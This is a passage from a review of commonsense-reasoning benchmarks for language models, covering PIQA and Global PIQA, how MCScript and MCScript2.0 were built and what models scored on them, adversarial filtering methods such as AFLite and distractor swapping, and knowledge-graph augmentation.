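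Across the six comparisons, the models with pictures scored between 0.4 points lower and 3.0 points higher than their text-only counterparts. The best result was 63.7%, well below RoBERTa. Pictures helped by a few points on pairs of answers that differ by one or two words, where knowledge of a single object should matter most. But even on questions about cooking, the subject VideoBERT was trained on, Yun and colleagues found no consistent difference in the kinds of mistakes the models made. They did not conclude that links between words and things are unimportant. Both models were small, and most PIQA questions are not about cooking. The experiment does show that adding pictures to a text model with the methods of 2021 did not readily fix its weakness on physical questions.

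Bisk and colleagues had argued for interaction, which is different from watching. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* They trained models that take in images and text by having them act in a simulated environment and adjust according to whether they received a reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The models got better at the task they practiced but did not reliably carry the improvement over to related tasks, even when these looked similar and followed the same physical principles. Models trained without interaction had the same weakness. A simulated exercise provides much less experience than years of handling objects, so the result does not refute Bisk and colleagues, but interaction alone, at this scale, did not produce the general physical sense they expected.

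Scores on everyday English questions like PIQA's no longer fit the view that language models fail at physical reasoning largely because of the limits of text. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports systematic failures on physical questions asked purely in words and attributes them largely to those limits. Part of its evidence comes from formal physics problems and from o1 and o3-mini, two OpenAI models that much stronger ones have since replaced.

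### Global PIQA

PIQA is in English, the language with the most text for models to learn from. *Global PIQA* (2025) extended its format to 141 language varieties in 24 writing systems, so researchers can also test models in languages with little text. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed, and the organizers offered them authorship in return.

Most of the questions are original. Contributors wrote at least 100 goals or situations per language, each with a right and a wrong solution, and drew on their own surroundings. The Finnish set covers saunas and log cabins, the Dutch set covers bicycle maintenance, and one of the French sets covers how to take the metro in Paris. One Yoruba contributor translated and adapted questions from the English PIQA. The organizers dropped about 2,000 of the roughly 31,000 submitted questions, including logic puzzles, programming questions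 and very easy ones. They then chose 100 per language, preferring questions tied to the local culture.

When the native-speaking contributors rechecked the chosen questions, they corrected 7.3% of them in the original language. They also replaced 22 questions in the Malayalam set that made no sense.

*Global PIQA* also covers social customs, well-known places and the order of events in time, so its scores measure general everyday knowledge, not only physical knowledge. More than half of the original questions mention local foods, customs or traditions, but a reader can often work out the answer from the rest of the sentence without knowing the custom.

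The original questions differ from one language to the next, so a low score could mean that a model reads the language poorly or that the questions are harder. To allow a direct comparison, two native English speakers wrote a common set with four options per question and no references to any one culture. Google's Gemini models translated it into the other languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The final set has 103 questions in 131 language varieties. The first draft had 109, of which 67 concern the properties and interactions of objects, 25 spatial relations and 23 the uses of objects, so this part resembles the English PIQA more closely than the original questions do.

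The table gives the best accuracy that any model reached in a selection of languages.

| Language | Original questions (chance 50%) | Translated questions (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 100% |
| Marwari (India) | 98% | 100% |
| Hausa (West Africa) | 98% | 99% |
| Lingala (Central Africa) | 72% | 92% |
| Urhobo (Nigeria) | 89% | 66% |
| Isoko (Nigeria) | 96% | 60% |
| Idoma (Nigeria) | 75% | 37% |
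| Ekpeye (Nigeria) | 70% | 32% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, answered every translated question correctly in English but only 32% of them in Ekpeye, a gap of 68 points. Two other 2026 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had gaps of 71 and 79 points between their best and worst languages. The questions mean the same in every language, so a model that answers all of them in English has the physical knowledge they require. It most likely fails in Ekpeye because it doesn't know the language well enough. However, models don't always score low in languages with little available text. The organizers put Marwari in the lowest category for available data, but the best model made no mistakes in it, perhaps because Marwari is close to Hindi.

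A model's score on these questions about everyday physics depends heavily on how well it knows the language of the question, even though shells and straws behave the same everywhere. This is what one would expect if most of the model's physical knowledge came from text, but it is not proof, because developers also train models such as Gemini on images.

Human accuracy averaged 95.1% on the original questions, almost the same as on the English PIQA, but that average comes from 15 annotators in 12 language varieties, which included none of the four Nigerian languages in the table. Ekpeye and Idoma therefore have no human score, and poor translations that remained after correction could explain part of the gap there.

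## MCScript2.0: questions about stories with sentences hidden

SIQA and PIQA give the model a sentence or two, while MCScript2.0 gives it a whole story. A story usually contains the answers to questions about it, so Ostermann and colleagues needed questions that were specific to one story but that the story did not answer. Their group at Saarland University in Germany had tried this earlier with MCScript, and they designed MCScript2.0 largely to correct that set's faults.

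### The first MCScript and its stock answers

*MCScript* (Ostermann, Modi and colleagues, 2018) describes three trials of ways to collect questions. When people wrote questions about a story they had seen, the questions kept too close to its wording. When the researchers moved questions from one story to another about the same activity, most stopped making sense because they asked for details that the new story didn't have. In the last trial, people saw no story and wrote questions about an everyday activity, or scenario, such as eating in a restaurant.

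The researchers kept this last method. Each crowd worker imagined telling a child a story about a given scenario, then wrote 15 questions to check whether the child had understood it. The researchers paired these questions at random with stories about the same scenario. The finished set had 13,939 questions on 2,119 stories and 110 scenarios, and 27.4% of the questions required common sense.

A question written without a story in mind tends to have the same answer in every story. "Where did they wash their hair?" is almost always answered by "in the shower", and "Where did they make the scrambled eggs?" by "on the stove". Few of the stories cover a long time, so "just a few minutes" is a safe answer to how long it took to pump up the tires.

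A team at MITRE, an American research organization, found out how much these regularities are worth. Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE at SemEval-2018 Task 11*, trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted clues. For each answer it computes

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature of the wording, such as the length of the answer, the number of words it shares with the story, or whether one particular word occurs in the question and another in the answer. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the model picks the answer with the higher probability. For example, it learned to favor "narrator" when the question contains "who", because most stories are in the first person.

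This logistic regression classifier had no knowledge graph and learned its vocabulary only from MCScript's own training questions, yet it got 79.7% of the test questions right. The Saarland group had organized a contest on the set. Ostermann, Roth and colleagues (2018) report in *SemEval-2018 Task 11* that the winner reached 84% and that the logistic regression would have come fourth on its own. People got 98%. Merkhofer and colleagues also trained a network that saw only the two answers, without the question or the story. It got 71.9% of their development questions right, about the same as the 72.0% that a standard reading network of the time scored on the test questions when it was also given the story.

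That reading network, the attentive reader, weights the parts of a story by their relevance to the question. It did better on questions labeled as needing commonsense (75.2%) than on those the story answers (70.9%), though one would expect the opposite. Ostermann and colleagues concluded that it had memorized the usual answers for each scenario.

MCScript might still have been useful if the questions that the simple classifier missed depended on scripts. Ostermann and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 such questions and found that script knowledge was only marginally relevant to over 90% of them. The sample is small, and the researchers who judged it were also arguing for a replacement, but the result is too lopsided for sampling error alone to overturn. The researchers also point out that many MCScript questions call for general commonsense instead of script knowledge. For example,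 one story describes digging a hole and planting a tree, and the question is whether help would have made it easier. Most people would answer yes, but they would give the same answer about an unrelated task such as moving a sofa.

### Choosing which sentence to hide

For MCScript2.0, workers saw the story while they wrote their questions, and the researchers then removed the sentences that the questions came from. The researchers reused the MCScript stories and collected 20 new ones for each of 90 new scenarios, which made 3,919 stories on 200 scenarios. Workers had to tell each story "as if talking to a child", which keeps the language simple and avoids reporting bias. People telling a child about baking or camping mention small steps that they would mostly leave out for adults, and the researchers could only hide steps that were written down.

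The researchers took every fourth sentence of a story as a possible target. To avoid sentences with too much or too little information, they kept only those with fewer than 20 tokens and at least two noun phrases, such as "the tent". Stories had about two targets on average.

The researchers first highlighted the target sentence and let workers ask anything about it, but many of the questions were too general or made no sense. They then used a grammar program to extract the noun phrases and verb phrases from each target sentence and gave workers one phrase at a time. Noun phrases usually name the participants in a script (its people and objects), and verb phrases name its events. One group of workers wrote questions whose answer was the given noun phrase. Another group wrote questions about time, such as when or how long, for the given verb phrase.

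Workers could not write yes/no questions, which had made up 29% of the questions in MCScript. Every question needed at least four words and had to refer to the storyteller as "they".

### How hiding turns a lookup into an inference

The researchers showed workers a camping story as an example. The campers drive for four hours, find their spot and unpack the car. In the next sentence, which is a target, they pitch the tent and then start making a fire for dinner. After that they collect wood, get the fire roaring, put the food on it, and later curl up in their sleeping bags. Two of the sample questions are "What did they light to make dinner?" and "When did they pitch the tent?"

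While the target sentence is visible, a reader can look up both answers. When it is hidden, the question about the fire is still easy, because in the next sentence the food is on the fire. The question about the tent is harder, because no other sentence mentions putting it up. The story mentions the arrival and the sleeping bags, but the reader has to know that campers pitch a tent after they arrive and before they sleep in it.

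Two published questions about setting a table also differ in whether the text answers them. The narrator expects 13 or 14 guests, counts out the spoons, forks and knives, and sets each place. A hidden sentence mentioned putting out plates for the guests. Readers can still answer "Who are the plate and cup for?" from the text, because another sentence mentions the guests. They can't find the answer to "When did they bring the items over to the table?" there, because the story no longer mentions carrying anything. The options for that question are "after counting them" and "after placing them on the table".

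Ostermann and colleagues classify this question as needing script knowledge. But a reader can also reject the wrong option from the meaning of the words, because nobody brings something to a table when it is already there.

Stories tend to mention an event once and a participant several times, so hiding one sentence is more likely to remove every mention of an event than of a participant. Consistent with this, workers later labeled more than 60% of "when" and "how" questions as needing script knowledge, compared with less than half of "what" questions.

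Sometimes a story leaves out two steps in a row. In another story, a dissatisfied customer types a letter to a restaurant's headquarters, ends it with "Sincerely" and a name, folds it and mails it. The text mentions neither printing nor signing. One question asks when the customer signed, with the choices "After the letter was printed" and "After putting the letter in the envelope". To answer, the reader has to place both missing steps between the typing and the folding.

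### Labels, answers and final counts

A new group of workers received the stories without the target sentences, along with up to 12 questions per story. Five workers gave each question one of four labels. Those who chose "text-based" or "script-based" also wrote a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Those who chose "unfitting" or "unknown" had to write a new question instead, so choosing these labels did not save any work.

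| Label | What it means | Before checking | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script-based | The answer follows from knowledge of the activity | 12,433 | 9,935 |
| Text-based | The remaining text contains the answer | 9,357 | 7,908 |
| Text-or-script | At least three workers found an answer but disagreed about its source | 2,403 | 1,978 |
| Unfitting | The question makes no sense for this story | 3,240 | – |
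| Unknown | Neither the text nor the script gives the answer | 6,457 | – |

At least three of the five workers had to agree on a label, except for "text-or-script", which the researchers added afterward for questions that most workers could answer. They dropped a further 8,242 questions that had no clear majority. Of the rest, 29% were unanswerable. Hiding a sentence often removes a detail that readers can't infer from a script. For instance, they can't work out what campers ate from knowing how camping trips usually go.

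The researchers merged answers with nearly the same wording, then used the one most workers had given as the right answer. An algorithm picked the workers' wrong answer that was hardest for a simple classifier to tell from the right one.

Four student assistants then checked everything by hand. They discarded 152 incoherent stories and deleted 3,388 questions that were duplicates or nonsense. They also replaced 1,620 right answers and 2,977 wrong answers that crowd workers had written. The final set has 19,821 questions on 3,487 texts. Half of the questions are script-based, nearly twice the share in MCScript.

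The label "script-based" shows where workers thought the answer came from, and it covers more than scripts in the strict sense. In a story about serving a beer, one question asks why the narrator received a nice tip. The right answer is that the customer was happy with the service, which depends as much on the social knowledge that SIQA tests as on the usual order of events in a bar. A model may also be able to answer a script-based question without knowing the script, since the wording of the two options may give the answer away.

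The researchers divided the set into 14,191 training, 2,020 development and 3,610 test questions, and kept each story within one part. They put all the stories about five randomly chosen scenarios into the test set, so some test questions are about activities that don't appear in the training data. For each of the other 195 scenarios, the training data has on average about 13 stories and 73 questions.

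### Results at release

Ostermann and colleagues ran the same three models on both sets: the logistic regression, the attentive reader and TriAN, the network with facts from ConceptNet. Wang, Sun and colleagues built TriAN and won the MCScript contest with it (*Yuanfudao at SemEval-2018 Task 11*, 2018). The version in the table scores 80% on MCScript, not their 84%, because it is a single network rather than a combination of several and had no extra training on other reading questions. All these models are long obsolete, but the differences between columns still reveal something about the questions.

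| | MCScript: all | Script-based | Text-based | MCScript2.0: all | Script-based | Text-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79% | 76% | 81% | 61% | 56% | 67% |
| Attentive reader | 72% | 75% | 71% | 65% | 63% | 68% |
| TriAN | 80% | 79% | 81% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| People | 98% | | | 97% | | |

On MCScript2.0, every model did worse on script-based questions than on text-based ones, by 5 to 11 points. On MCScript the gap was at most 5 points, and the attentive reader model did better on script-based questions. The wider gap is the best evidence that the new procedure worked, because a model can no longer make up for not knowing the script by memorizing the usual answer for each scenario. The logistic regression lost the most points, but this is weak evidence because the same classifier had guided the choice of wrong answers, so the set was bound to be hard for it.

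The paper reports that TriAN's accuracy is 12% lower on MCScript2.0 than on MCScript. That figure matches the drop on script-based questions, from 79% to 67%. Over all questions, accuracy fell 8 points, from 80% to 72%.

Only part of the drop comes from the hidden sentences. The researchers also made a version of MCScript2.0 with answers chosen the old way. From TriAN's results on it, they attributed about two-thirds of the drop to the new way of choosing answers and a third to the new questions. If that split applies to the 8-point drop, the new questions lowered TriAN's score by about 3 points. The 90 new scenarios made no difference, since the models did as well on them as on the old ones.

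Questions beginning with "when" were the hardest for all three models, and the logistic regression was close to chance on them. Many of TriAN's mistakes involved the usual order of events. One question asks when somebody put the nozzle in their tank, and the options are "before filling up with gas" and "after filling up with gas". The options differ in one word, and the story does not mention the nozzle going in, so matching words between the story and the answers cannot help. RoBERTa had the same difficulty with "before" and "after" in PIQA.

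"How" questions were the easiest, and Ostermann and colleagues give two reasons. Many ask for a number that is still in the text, such as how many slices someone put on a plate. Others ask how long an activity usually takes. Because most of the stories cover a short time, these answers are similar across scenarios and a model can memorize them, a weakness left over from the original MCScript. Workers labeled more than 60% of the "how" questions script-based, so looking up numbers in the text probably can't explain the high accuracy on its own.

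### The 2019 shared task

*Commonsense Inference in Natural Language Processing (COIN)* (Ostermann, Zhang and colleagues, November 2019) reports the results of a shared task, a contest in which all teams work on the same data. Five teams entered systems for MCScript2.0, and all of them fine-tuned pretrained language models, which none of the three earlier systems used. The table also includes two of those earlier systems for comparison. "Unseen activities" are the five scenarios that appear only in the test set.

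| System | Language model | All questions | Script-based | Unseen activities | "When" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSH-SJTU | XLNet | 90.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| IIT-KGP | BERT and XLNet | 90.5% | 89.4% | 93.1% | 89.7% |
| BLCU-NLP | BERT | 84.2% | 81.2% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| JDA | BERT | 80.7% | 77.5% | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| KARNA | BERT | 73.3% | 69.7% | 72.9% | 68.3% |
| TriAN | none | 71.5% | 66.6% | 67.3% | 64.7% |
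| Logistic regression | none | 60.8% | 56.2% | 54.4% | 54.6% |

XLNet was a newer model of the same general type as BERT. The winning team, from the company Ping An Smart Health and the university SJTU, trained it on RACE, a large set of reading questions from exams, and SWAG, a set about what happens next in a situation, before training it on MCScript2.0. The runner-up averaged the predictions of BERT and XLNet, both also trained on RACE beforehand. The difference between the two best systems was not statistically significant. The best score is (90.6 − 50) / (97 − 50) = 0.86 of the way from chance to human accuracy, compared with 0.46 for TriAN's 71.5%.

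The two best systems did almost equally well on script-based questions and the rest, while the systems built on BERT alone still scored about 3 points lower on script-based questions than overall. Two teams, JDA and KARNA, added facts from knowledge graphs but finished behind the teams that relied on language models and extra training questions.

According to the report, all systems did better on the unseen activities than on the test set as a whole, but its figures show this only for the two best systems. The other three submitted systems did slightly worse, TriAN lost 4 points, and the logistic regression fell to 54%, hardly better than guessing. The unseen activities account for at most 100 stories, or roughly 570 questions, so a difference of one or two points could be chance. Still, the figures suggest that the older systems relied partly on having seen the activity in training, and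 that the best two did not. If so, the pretrained models already had some knowledge of everyday activities.

"When" questions were no longer clearly the hardest, although the report calls them the most challenging type for all systems. The winner scored 89% on "when", "where" and "how" questions, and JDA did worst on "where". Ostermann and colleagues still found many questions about the usual order of events among those the winner got wrong.

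They did not consider the problem solved, since the best system was still about 7 points behind people. But they also thought the result showed a need for harder datasets, where models gain less from repetition in the training data or from earlier training on similar questions.

### Use since 2019

Few researchers have used MCScript2.0 since then. One exception is *Identify, Align, and Integrate*, the 2021 comparison of knowledge graphs, which included the dataset because it was not expected to favor any of the graphs.

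There appear to be no published MCScript2.0 scores for models from 2025 or 2026. Newer reading tests draw on other sources. *MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has 2,103 questions covering 13 reading skills. Its 200 commonsense questions come from Cosmos QA, another set of questions about short texts, with answers that go beyond what the text states. The best of the 28 models tested answered 73.5% of the commonsense questions correctly, and most answered between 45% and 60%. These scores are a poor guide to how the same models would do on MCScript2.0, because Ma and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of three small models had answered wrongly. They did no detailed manual check of the answers, so some of the remaining questions may be hard only because the official answer is wrong. All 28 models are also well behind current ones.

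Current models would probably score close to people on MCScript2.0, since systems from 2019 already reached 90%. A benchmark is little help in comparing strong models when they all score in the nineties, which may be one reason MCScript2.0 has fallen out of use.

In later research on scripts, models write the scripts themselves. *ScEdit* (2025), for example, uses scripts to assess knowledge editing, the practice of changing particular facts in a trained model. Its scripts are lists of steps toward a goal, not stories. When a model writes the steps, there are no answer options to hint at the correct answer, but the steps have to be checked. *ScEdit* uses both automatic scoring and human evaluators for this.

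## How adversarial filtering chooses or removes questions

All three teams expected crowd workers to leave annotation artifacts in the answers, and they used quite different forms of adversarial filtering to reduce them. In adversarial filtering, researchers train a classifier and then remove questions, or pick distractors, so that the classifier can no longer guess the answer.

| | MCScript2.0 | PIQA | SIQA |
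|---|---|---|---|
| What the filter changes | Swaps the distractor | Removes the question | Removes the question |
| Filtering model | Logistic regression on surface features | Linear classifiers on BERT-large's representations | Neural classifier of style |
| Questions filtered | All | All | Development and test only |

### Cues in earlier inference datasets

Researchers learned how strong annotation artifacts can be from inference datasets, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. For SNLI, a large set of this kind, workers read a sentence and wrote a second one that, given the first, had to be true, might be true or could not be true. A model must say which of the three applies. The second sentence alone should not reveal the answer, so a model that sees nothing else should be right about a third of the time. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*,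 cite a 2018 result of about 67% for such models. RoBERTa later reached 72.0% in tests by Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. In FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, the main cue was negation, and models could often guess the verdict without any evidence.

These cues are hard to spot by reading. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) explains that they come from writers unconsciously repeating the same strategy, so they don't show in any single question. A program that compares thousands of questions has a better chance of finding them.

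### MCScript2.0: swapping the distractor

For each MCScript2.0 question, the crowd workers had supplied three to five wrong answers, and only one could be the distractor. Ostermann and colleagues adapted an algorithm from SWAG to choose the hardest one. It works as follows:

1. Pick one wrong answer at random for every question.
2. Divide the stories into batches of 250 and keep all the questions on a story together.
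3. Set one batch aside and train the classifier on the others, with their current distractors.
4. Use the classifier to score every wrong answer in the batch set aside, and make the one it rates most likely to be right the new distractor.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each batch, then start another pass, until a full pass changes 50 or fewer distractors.

The classifier is the logistic regression model that had done so well on the first MCScript. Suppose workers had written three wrong answers to the question about when the pan went into the oven: "after eating the cake", "last Christmas" and "on the way to work". A classifier that has learned to favor answers sharing words with the story would rate "after eating the cake" highest, so that answer becomes the distractor. Both options are now about the cake, and a reader needs to know the order of events to choose between them.

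The classifier's accuracy fell close to chance after one pass, whatever the batch size. But the same kind of classifier, trained from scratch on the finished set, got 61% of the test questions right. Part of the difference may come from the distractors that student assistants replaced by hand, because nobody had picked the replacements to fool the classifier.

Swapping answers keeps every question, so the set doesn't lose any topic or skill. But the distractor that looks most plausible may actually be right. This may be one reason the assistants replaced nearly twice as many distractors as right answers, although Ostermann and colleagues say only that the replaced answers were inappropriate.

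### PIQA: removing whole questions with AFLite

Each PIQA question has only one wrong answer, so there were no others to swap in. Bisk and colleagues instead used AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which Sakaguchi and colleagues had developed for WinoGrande. WinoGrande has about 44,000 sentences with a blank, and the model decides which of two people or things the blank refers to.

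Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on 5,000 of their questions, then used it to convert each remaining question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. AFLite trains many linear classifiers on these vectors. A linear classifier just multiplies the numbers by weights and adds the results, so it can succeed only if the answer is already easy to read from the vector.

For the details, Bisk and colleagues refer to the WinoGrande paper. In each round there, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained 64 linear classifiers. Each one learned from 10,000 questions drawn at random and predicted the answers to the rest. Every question then received a predictability score:

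score = correct predictions for the question / all predictions for the question

In each round, AFLite removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, all with scores of at least 0.75. It stopped when a round removed fewer than 500 or when 10,000 or fewer questions were left.

In an invented example in PIQA's format, the goal is to get old wax out of a candle jar. The right solution is "Put the jar in the freezer, then tap out the wax", and the trick is "Do not put the jar in the freezer, then tap out the wax". Some workers made their tricks by adding a negation, so the classifiers can learn that "do not" usually marks the wrong solution.

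Suppose 40,000 questions are left. Each classifier trains on a quarter of them, so about 48 of the 64 will be tested on this question. If 45 of them pick the right solution, its score is 45/48 = 0.94, which is high enough for removal. But if 500 other questions score higher, this one stays for another round. By then AFLite may have removed many other questions with negated tricks, so new classifiers train on fewer examples of the cue. If only 33 of 48 now choose correctly, the score is 0.69, which is too low for removal.

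It matters that AFLite removes examples in rounds. Le Bras and colleagues compared it on SNLI with a simpler method that used one classifier and removed the most predictable examples all at once. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the examples left by the simpler method and 62.6% on an equally large set left by AFLite.

The method also has a mathematical basis. A dataset's bias is defined as the expected accuracy of simple classifiers on questions they haven't trained on, which can be shown to equal the average predictability score. The ideal filter would find the subset with the lowest average, but there are too many possible subsets to search. Removing the questions with the highest scores is an approximation, because the remaining scores change when the classifiers train again.

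AFLite can find cues that don't depend on particular words. For example, it removed a sentence from WinoGrande about a monkey that liked some balls and ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. A model can correctly answer that "them" refers to the balls by matching the pleasant word "exciting" to the thing the monkey liked.

### SIQA: filtering only the test

Sap and colleagues lightly filtered SIQA's development and test questions with a neural classifier of style. They also tried filtering the training questions, but this made no significant difference to performance, so they left the training set unfiltered.

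As a result, SIQA's training questions include some easy cases that are rarer in the test. A model that learns a cue from them benefits less from it on the test, which is useful if the aim is to avoid rewarding cues. However, SIQA's training and test questions therefore differ in difficulty by design, whereas AFLite filtered all three parts of PIQA.

### How much of the difficulty comes from filtering

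For MCScript2.0, Ostermann and colleagues directly compared the two ways of choosing answers and attributed about two-thirds of TriAN's drop in accuracy to the new one. But the older method also chose the correct answers differently, preferring those that shared the fewest words with the story, so the two-thirds reflects more than the change in distractors.

The filtering model was a logistic regression, not TriAN, so TriAN's lower accuracy suggests that the logistic regression relied on cues that other models also used. However, the two models share some features, such as the overlap between story and answer.

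Nobody can make the same calculation for PIQA from its paper, because Bisk and colleagues report scores only on the filtered questions. The indirect evidence is that BERT-large did worse than OpenAI's original GPT, an older and smaller model:

| Model | Parameters | PIQA test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 124 million | 69.2% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 66.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 77.1% |

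GPT beat BERT on PIQA, although BERT did better on most other benchmarks of the time, including SIQA, where it scored 64.5% to GPT's 63.0%. Bisk and colleagues were not surprised, since they had filtered PIQA against BERT. They also found fine-tuning unstable, particularly for BERT, so bad training runs may explain part of GPT's lead on PIQA.

A larger experiment supports their explanation. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues applied AFLite to the validation questions of four datasets, including SIQA. They repeated the filtering with 18 different models and tested all the models on each filtered version. A model usually fell several places in the ranking on the version it had filtered, and it never rose. The researchers chose SIQA as a set that nobody had filtered against a model, overlooking the light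 filter that Sap and colleagues had applied.

### Do filtered questions make a better test?

Le Bras and colleagues make the main case for filtering. On SNLI, filtering with AFLite reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. The accuracy of a version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each pair fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so filtering removed much of what that version had gained from cues.

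Models trained on filtered data also did better on other tests, most clearly on HANS, which is designed to detect models that judge two sentences by the words they share. RoBERTa's accuracy on the three types of question in HANS rose from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46% and from 22% to 39%, although the filtered data was only a third the size of the original. Gains on the remaining tests were small, and in a few cases accuracy fell. These results are good reasons to filter training data, but they are weaker support for filtering a test, because they do not show that a filtered test ranks models more accurately.

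Filtering out predictable questions may remove good ones. The vectors come from a model trained on the task, so they may contain real knowledge as well as cues. A question about whether soup needs a spoon or a fork could disappear from PIQA because BERT had learned the answer. Even the monkey sentence is debatable, since matching "exciting" with the favorite toy is close to what a person would do.

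Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that filtering can remove all the questions that test a skill the task needs, because the filtering model already has that skill. They add that a new model can do well on the filtered set either by making fewer mistakes than the filtering model or by making different ones, on questions that filtering removed.

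Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may remove "genuinely easy examples". Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering. If AFLite had removed only questions that models could answer from cues and people answered by understanding, people should have found the remaining questions about as easy as before.

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a method that removes questions that all the top open models answer correctly and with high confidence. It keeps a random 10% of these questions so that researchers would notice if a future model could no longer answer them.

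#### Rankings that depend on the filtering model

Phang and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on which model was used for filtering, even apart from the lower scores a model gets on questions filtered with that same model. Rankings changed most on SNLI and a similar inference dataset. On SIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

Some instability is likely because if a filter leaves only questions that all the models find hard, their scores move closer together, and a few questions can change the ranking. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this but do not reject filtering. They advise researchers to test many different models and not to judge a filtered set's difficulty by the score of the model that did the filtering. On that advice, BERT's 66.8% is a poor measure of how hard PIQA was in 2020, and the scores of GPT and RoBERTa are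 better.

#### Wrong and disputed answers

A model also fails a question when the official answer is wrong, so a filter that keeps the questions models fail tends to keep mislabeled ones. Phang and colleagues saw signs of this in the two inference sets, where five workers voted on each example. Stronger filtering models left more examples on which the workers disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled.

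Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect with photographs from ImageNet, a standard image recognition dataset that people have since relabeled. About 11% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that Guo's main group of 66 classifiers, trained on the original labels, all got wrong, 61% were mislabeled. By these figures, a filter that kept only the images every classifier got wrong would keep about a fifth of the mislabeled images and less than 2% of the correctly labeled ones.

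*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in SST-2, a dataset for classifying text as positive or negative, 75% of the 45 examples least expected under one large model were mislabeled.

Guo's filter is much stricter than AFLite, which removes the most predictable questions but does not require every model to fail on the rest. Human checking also helps keep out wrong answers. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear cases from images that a classifier got wrong, and its label error rate of about 10% is no higher than ImageNet's. Ostermann and colleagues checked MCScript2.0 by hand after filtering. For PIQA, people agreed with the official answer on 94.9% of the development questions that AFLite left in, so filtering cannot have filled the set with wrong answers.

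#### Filters from 2019

A filter removes only what the filtering model can detect. Namjoo and colleagues compared AFLite with their own method, which targets six features such as negation and length, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They measured the remaining cues by AUC, the probability that a classifier using those features rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. With 476 of the 790 pairs kept, AUC was 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after their method, compared with 0.715 for pairs kept at random. They built their method to lower this number, which gave it an advantage, but the result shows that AFLite can leave simple cues in place. On PIQA, the same features gave an AUC of 0.509, close to chance.

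Filtering doesn't keep a set difficult for long. In 2019, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, which had been filtered with RoBERTa. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that another system later reached 91.2%, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". The paper also notes that AFLite often broke up WinoGrande's pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Such pairs already protect against cues, because a model that relies on the shared wording gets one of the two wrong.

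Chizhov and colleagues raise a related problem with HellaSwag, a successor to SWAG. Its builders made it hard for the models of 2019, most of which were designed to classify text, and that difficulty may have little relevance to today's generative models. The same applies to PIQA, whose filter was built on BERT. Newer models score about as well as people on PIQA, but the choice of questions still reflects what BERT could predict in 2019.

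## Which outside knowledge raises accuracy on each set

Researchers have tried to raise accuracy by giving models the everyday facts they seemed to lack, usually from a knowledge graph. They found that a graph can help on one benchmark and make no difference on another. *Identify, Align, and Integrate* (Bauer and Bansal, 2021), a study of how to match a knowledge graph to a task, tested this on SIQA, PIQA and MCScript2.0.

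Researchers compared ATOMIC, ConceptNet and a graph they built from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides. For each PIQA goal, a program found guides with similar titles, picked out the words that the goal and the guide shared, and linked those words to their grammatical neighbors. They used this graph only on PIQA. They expected ATOMIC to suit SIQA and instructions to suit PIQA, with no clear favorite for MCScript2.0.

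The experiments used BERT-base for SIQA and MCScript2.0 and BERT-large for PIQA. Both models are obsolete, so the accuracies are out of date, but the comparison still helps show how a benchmark's construction determines which facts are useful.

### Identify, align and integrate

In the identification step, a program searches the graph for facts that connect a question to each of its options. In ConceptNet and the WikiHow graph, it looks for a link between a word in the question and a word in the option. ATOMIC's entries are whole phrases that rarely match exactly, so the program ranks them by the words they share with the question and the option, giving rare words more weight. Bauer and Bansal also tried a looser search that used only the option's words.

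The researchers also varied how they filtered facts and how much knowledge they gave BERT. A strict filter left each answer option with only a fact that no other option had, while a loose filter let options share facts. The amount of knowledge ranged from a single fact to a chain of linked facts or a small cluster.

For one SIQA question, the program found a chain of two ATOMIC entries. The first links having to go to the dentist with needing to make an appointment, and the second links picking somebody up from school with driving the kids home. The program chose the first because it resembled the question and the second because it resembled the answer. A search for a single fact returned only the school pickup entry. A ConceptNet search using only the words of the answer returned the unhelpful fact that "keep" is an antonym of "get rid".

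Chains of ATOMIC entries gave Bauer and Bansal their best results on SIQA, while single entries worked best on PIQA and MCScript2.0. They thought the chain worked better on SIQA because it has more context. Even so, neither entry connects the dentist with the school, so the model has to make that connection itself.

In the alignment step, the researchers added each option's fact to the end of the option and fine-tuned BERT on the longer text. They compared this model with a BERT trained and tested on the same questions without facts. For the main comparison they kept only questions where every option had a fact, since a model could otherwise learn to pick whichever option had one. They tested the model trained with facts twice, once with facts in the test questions and once without.

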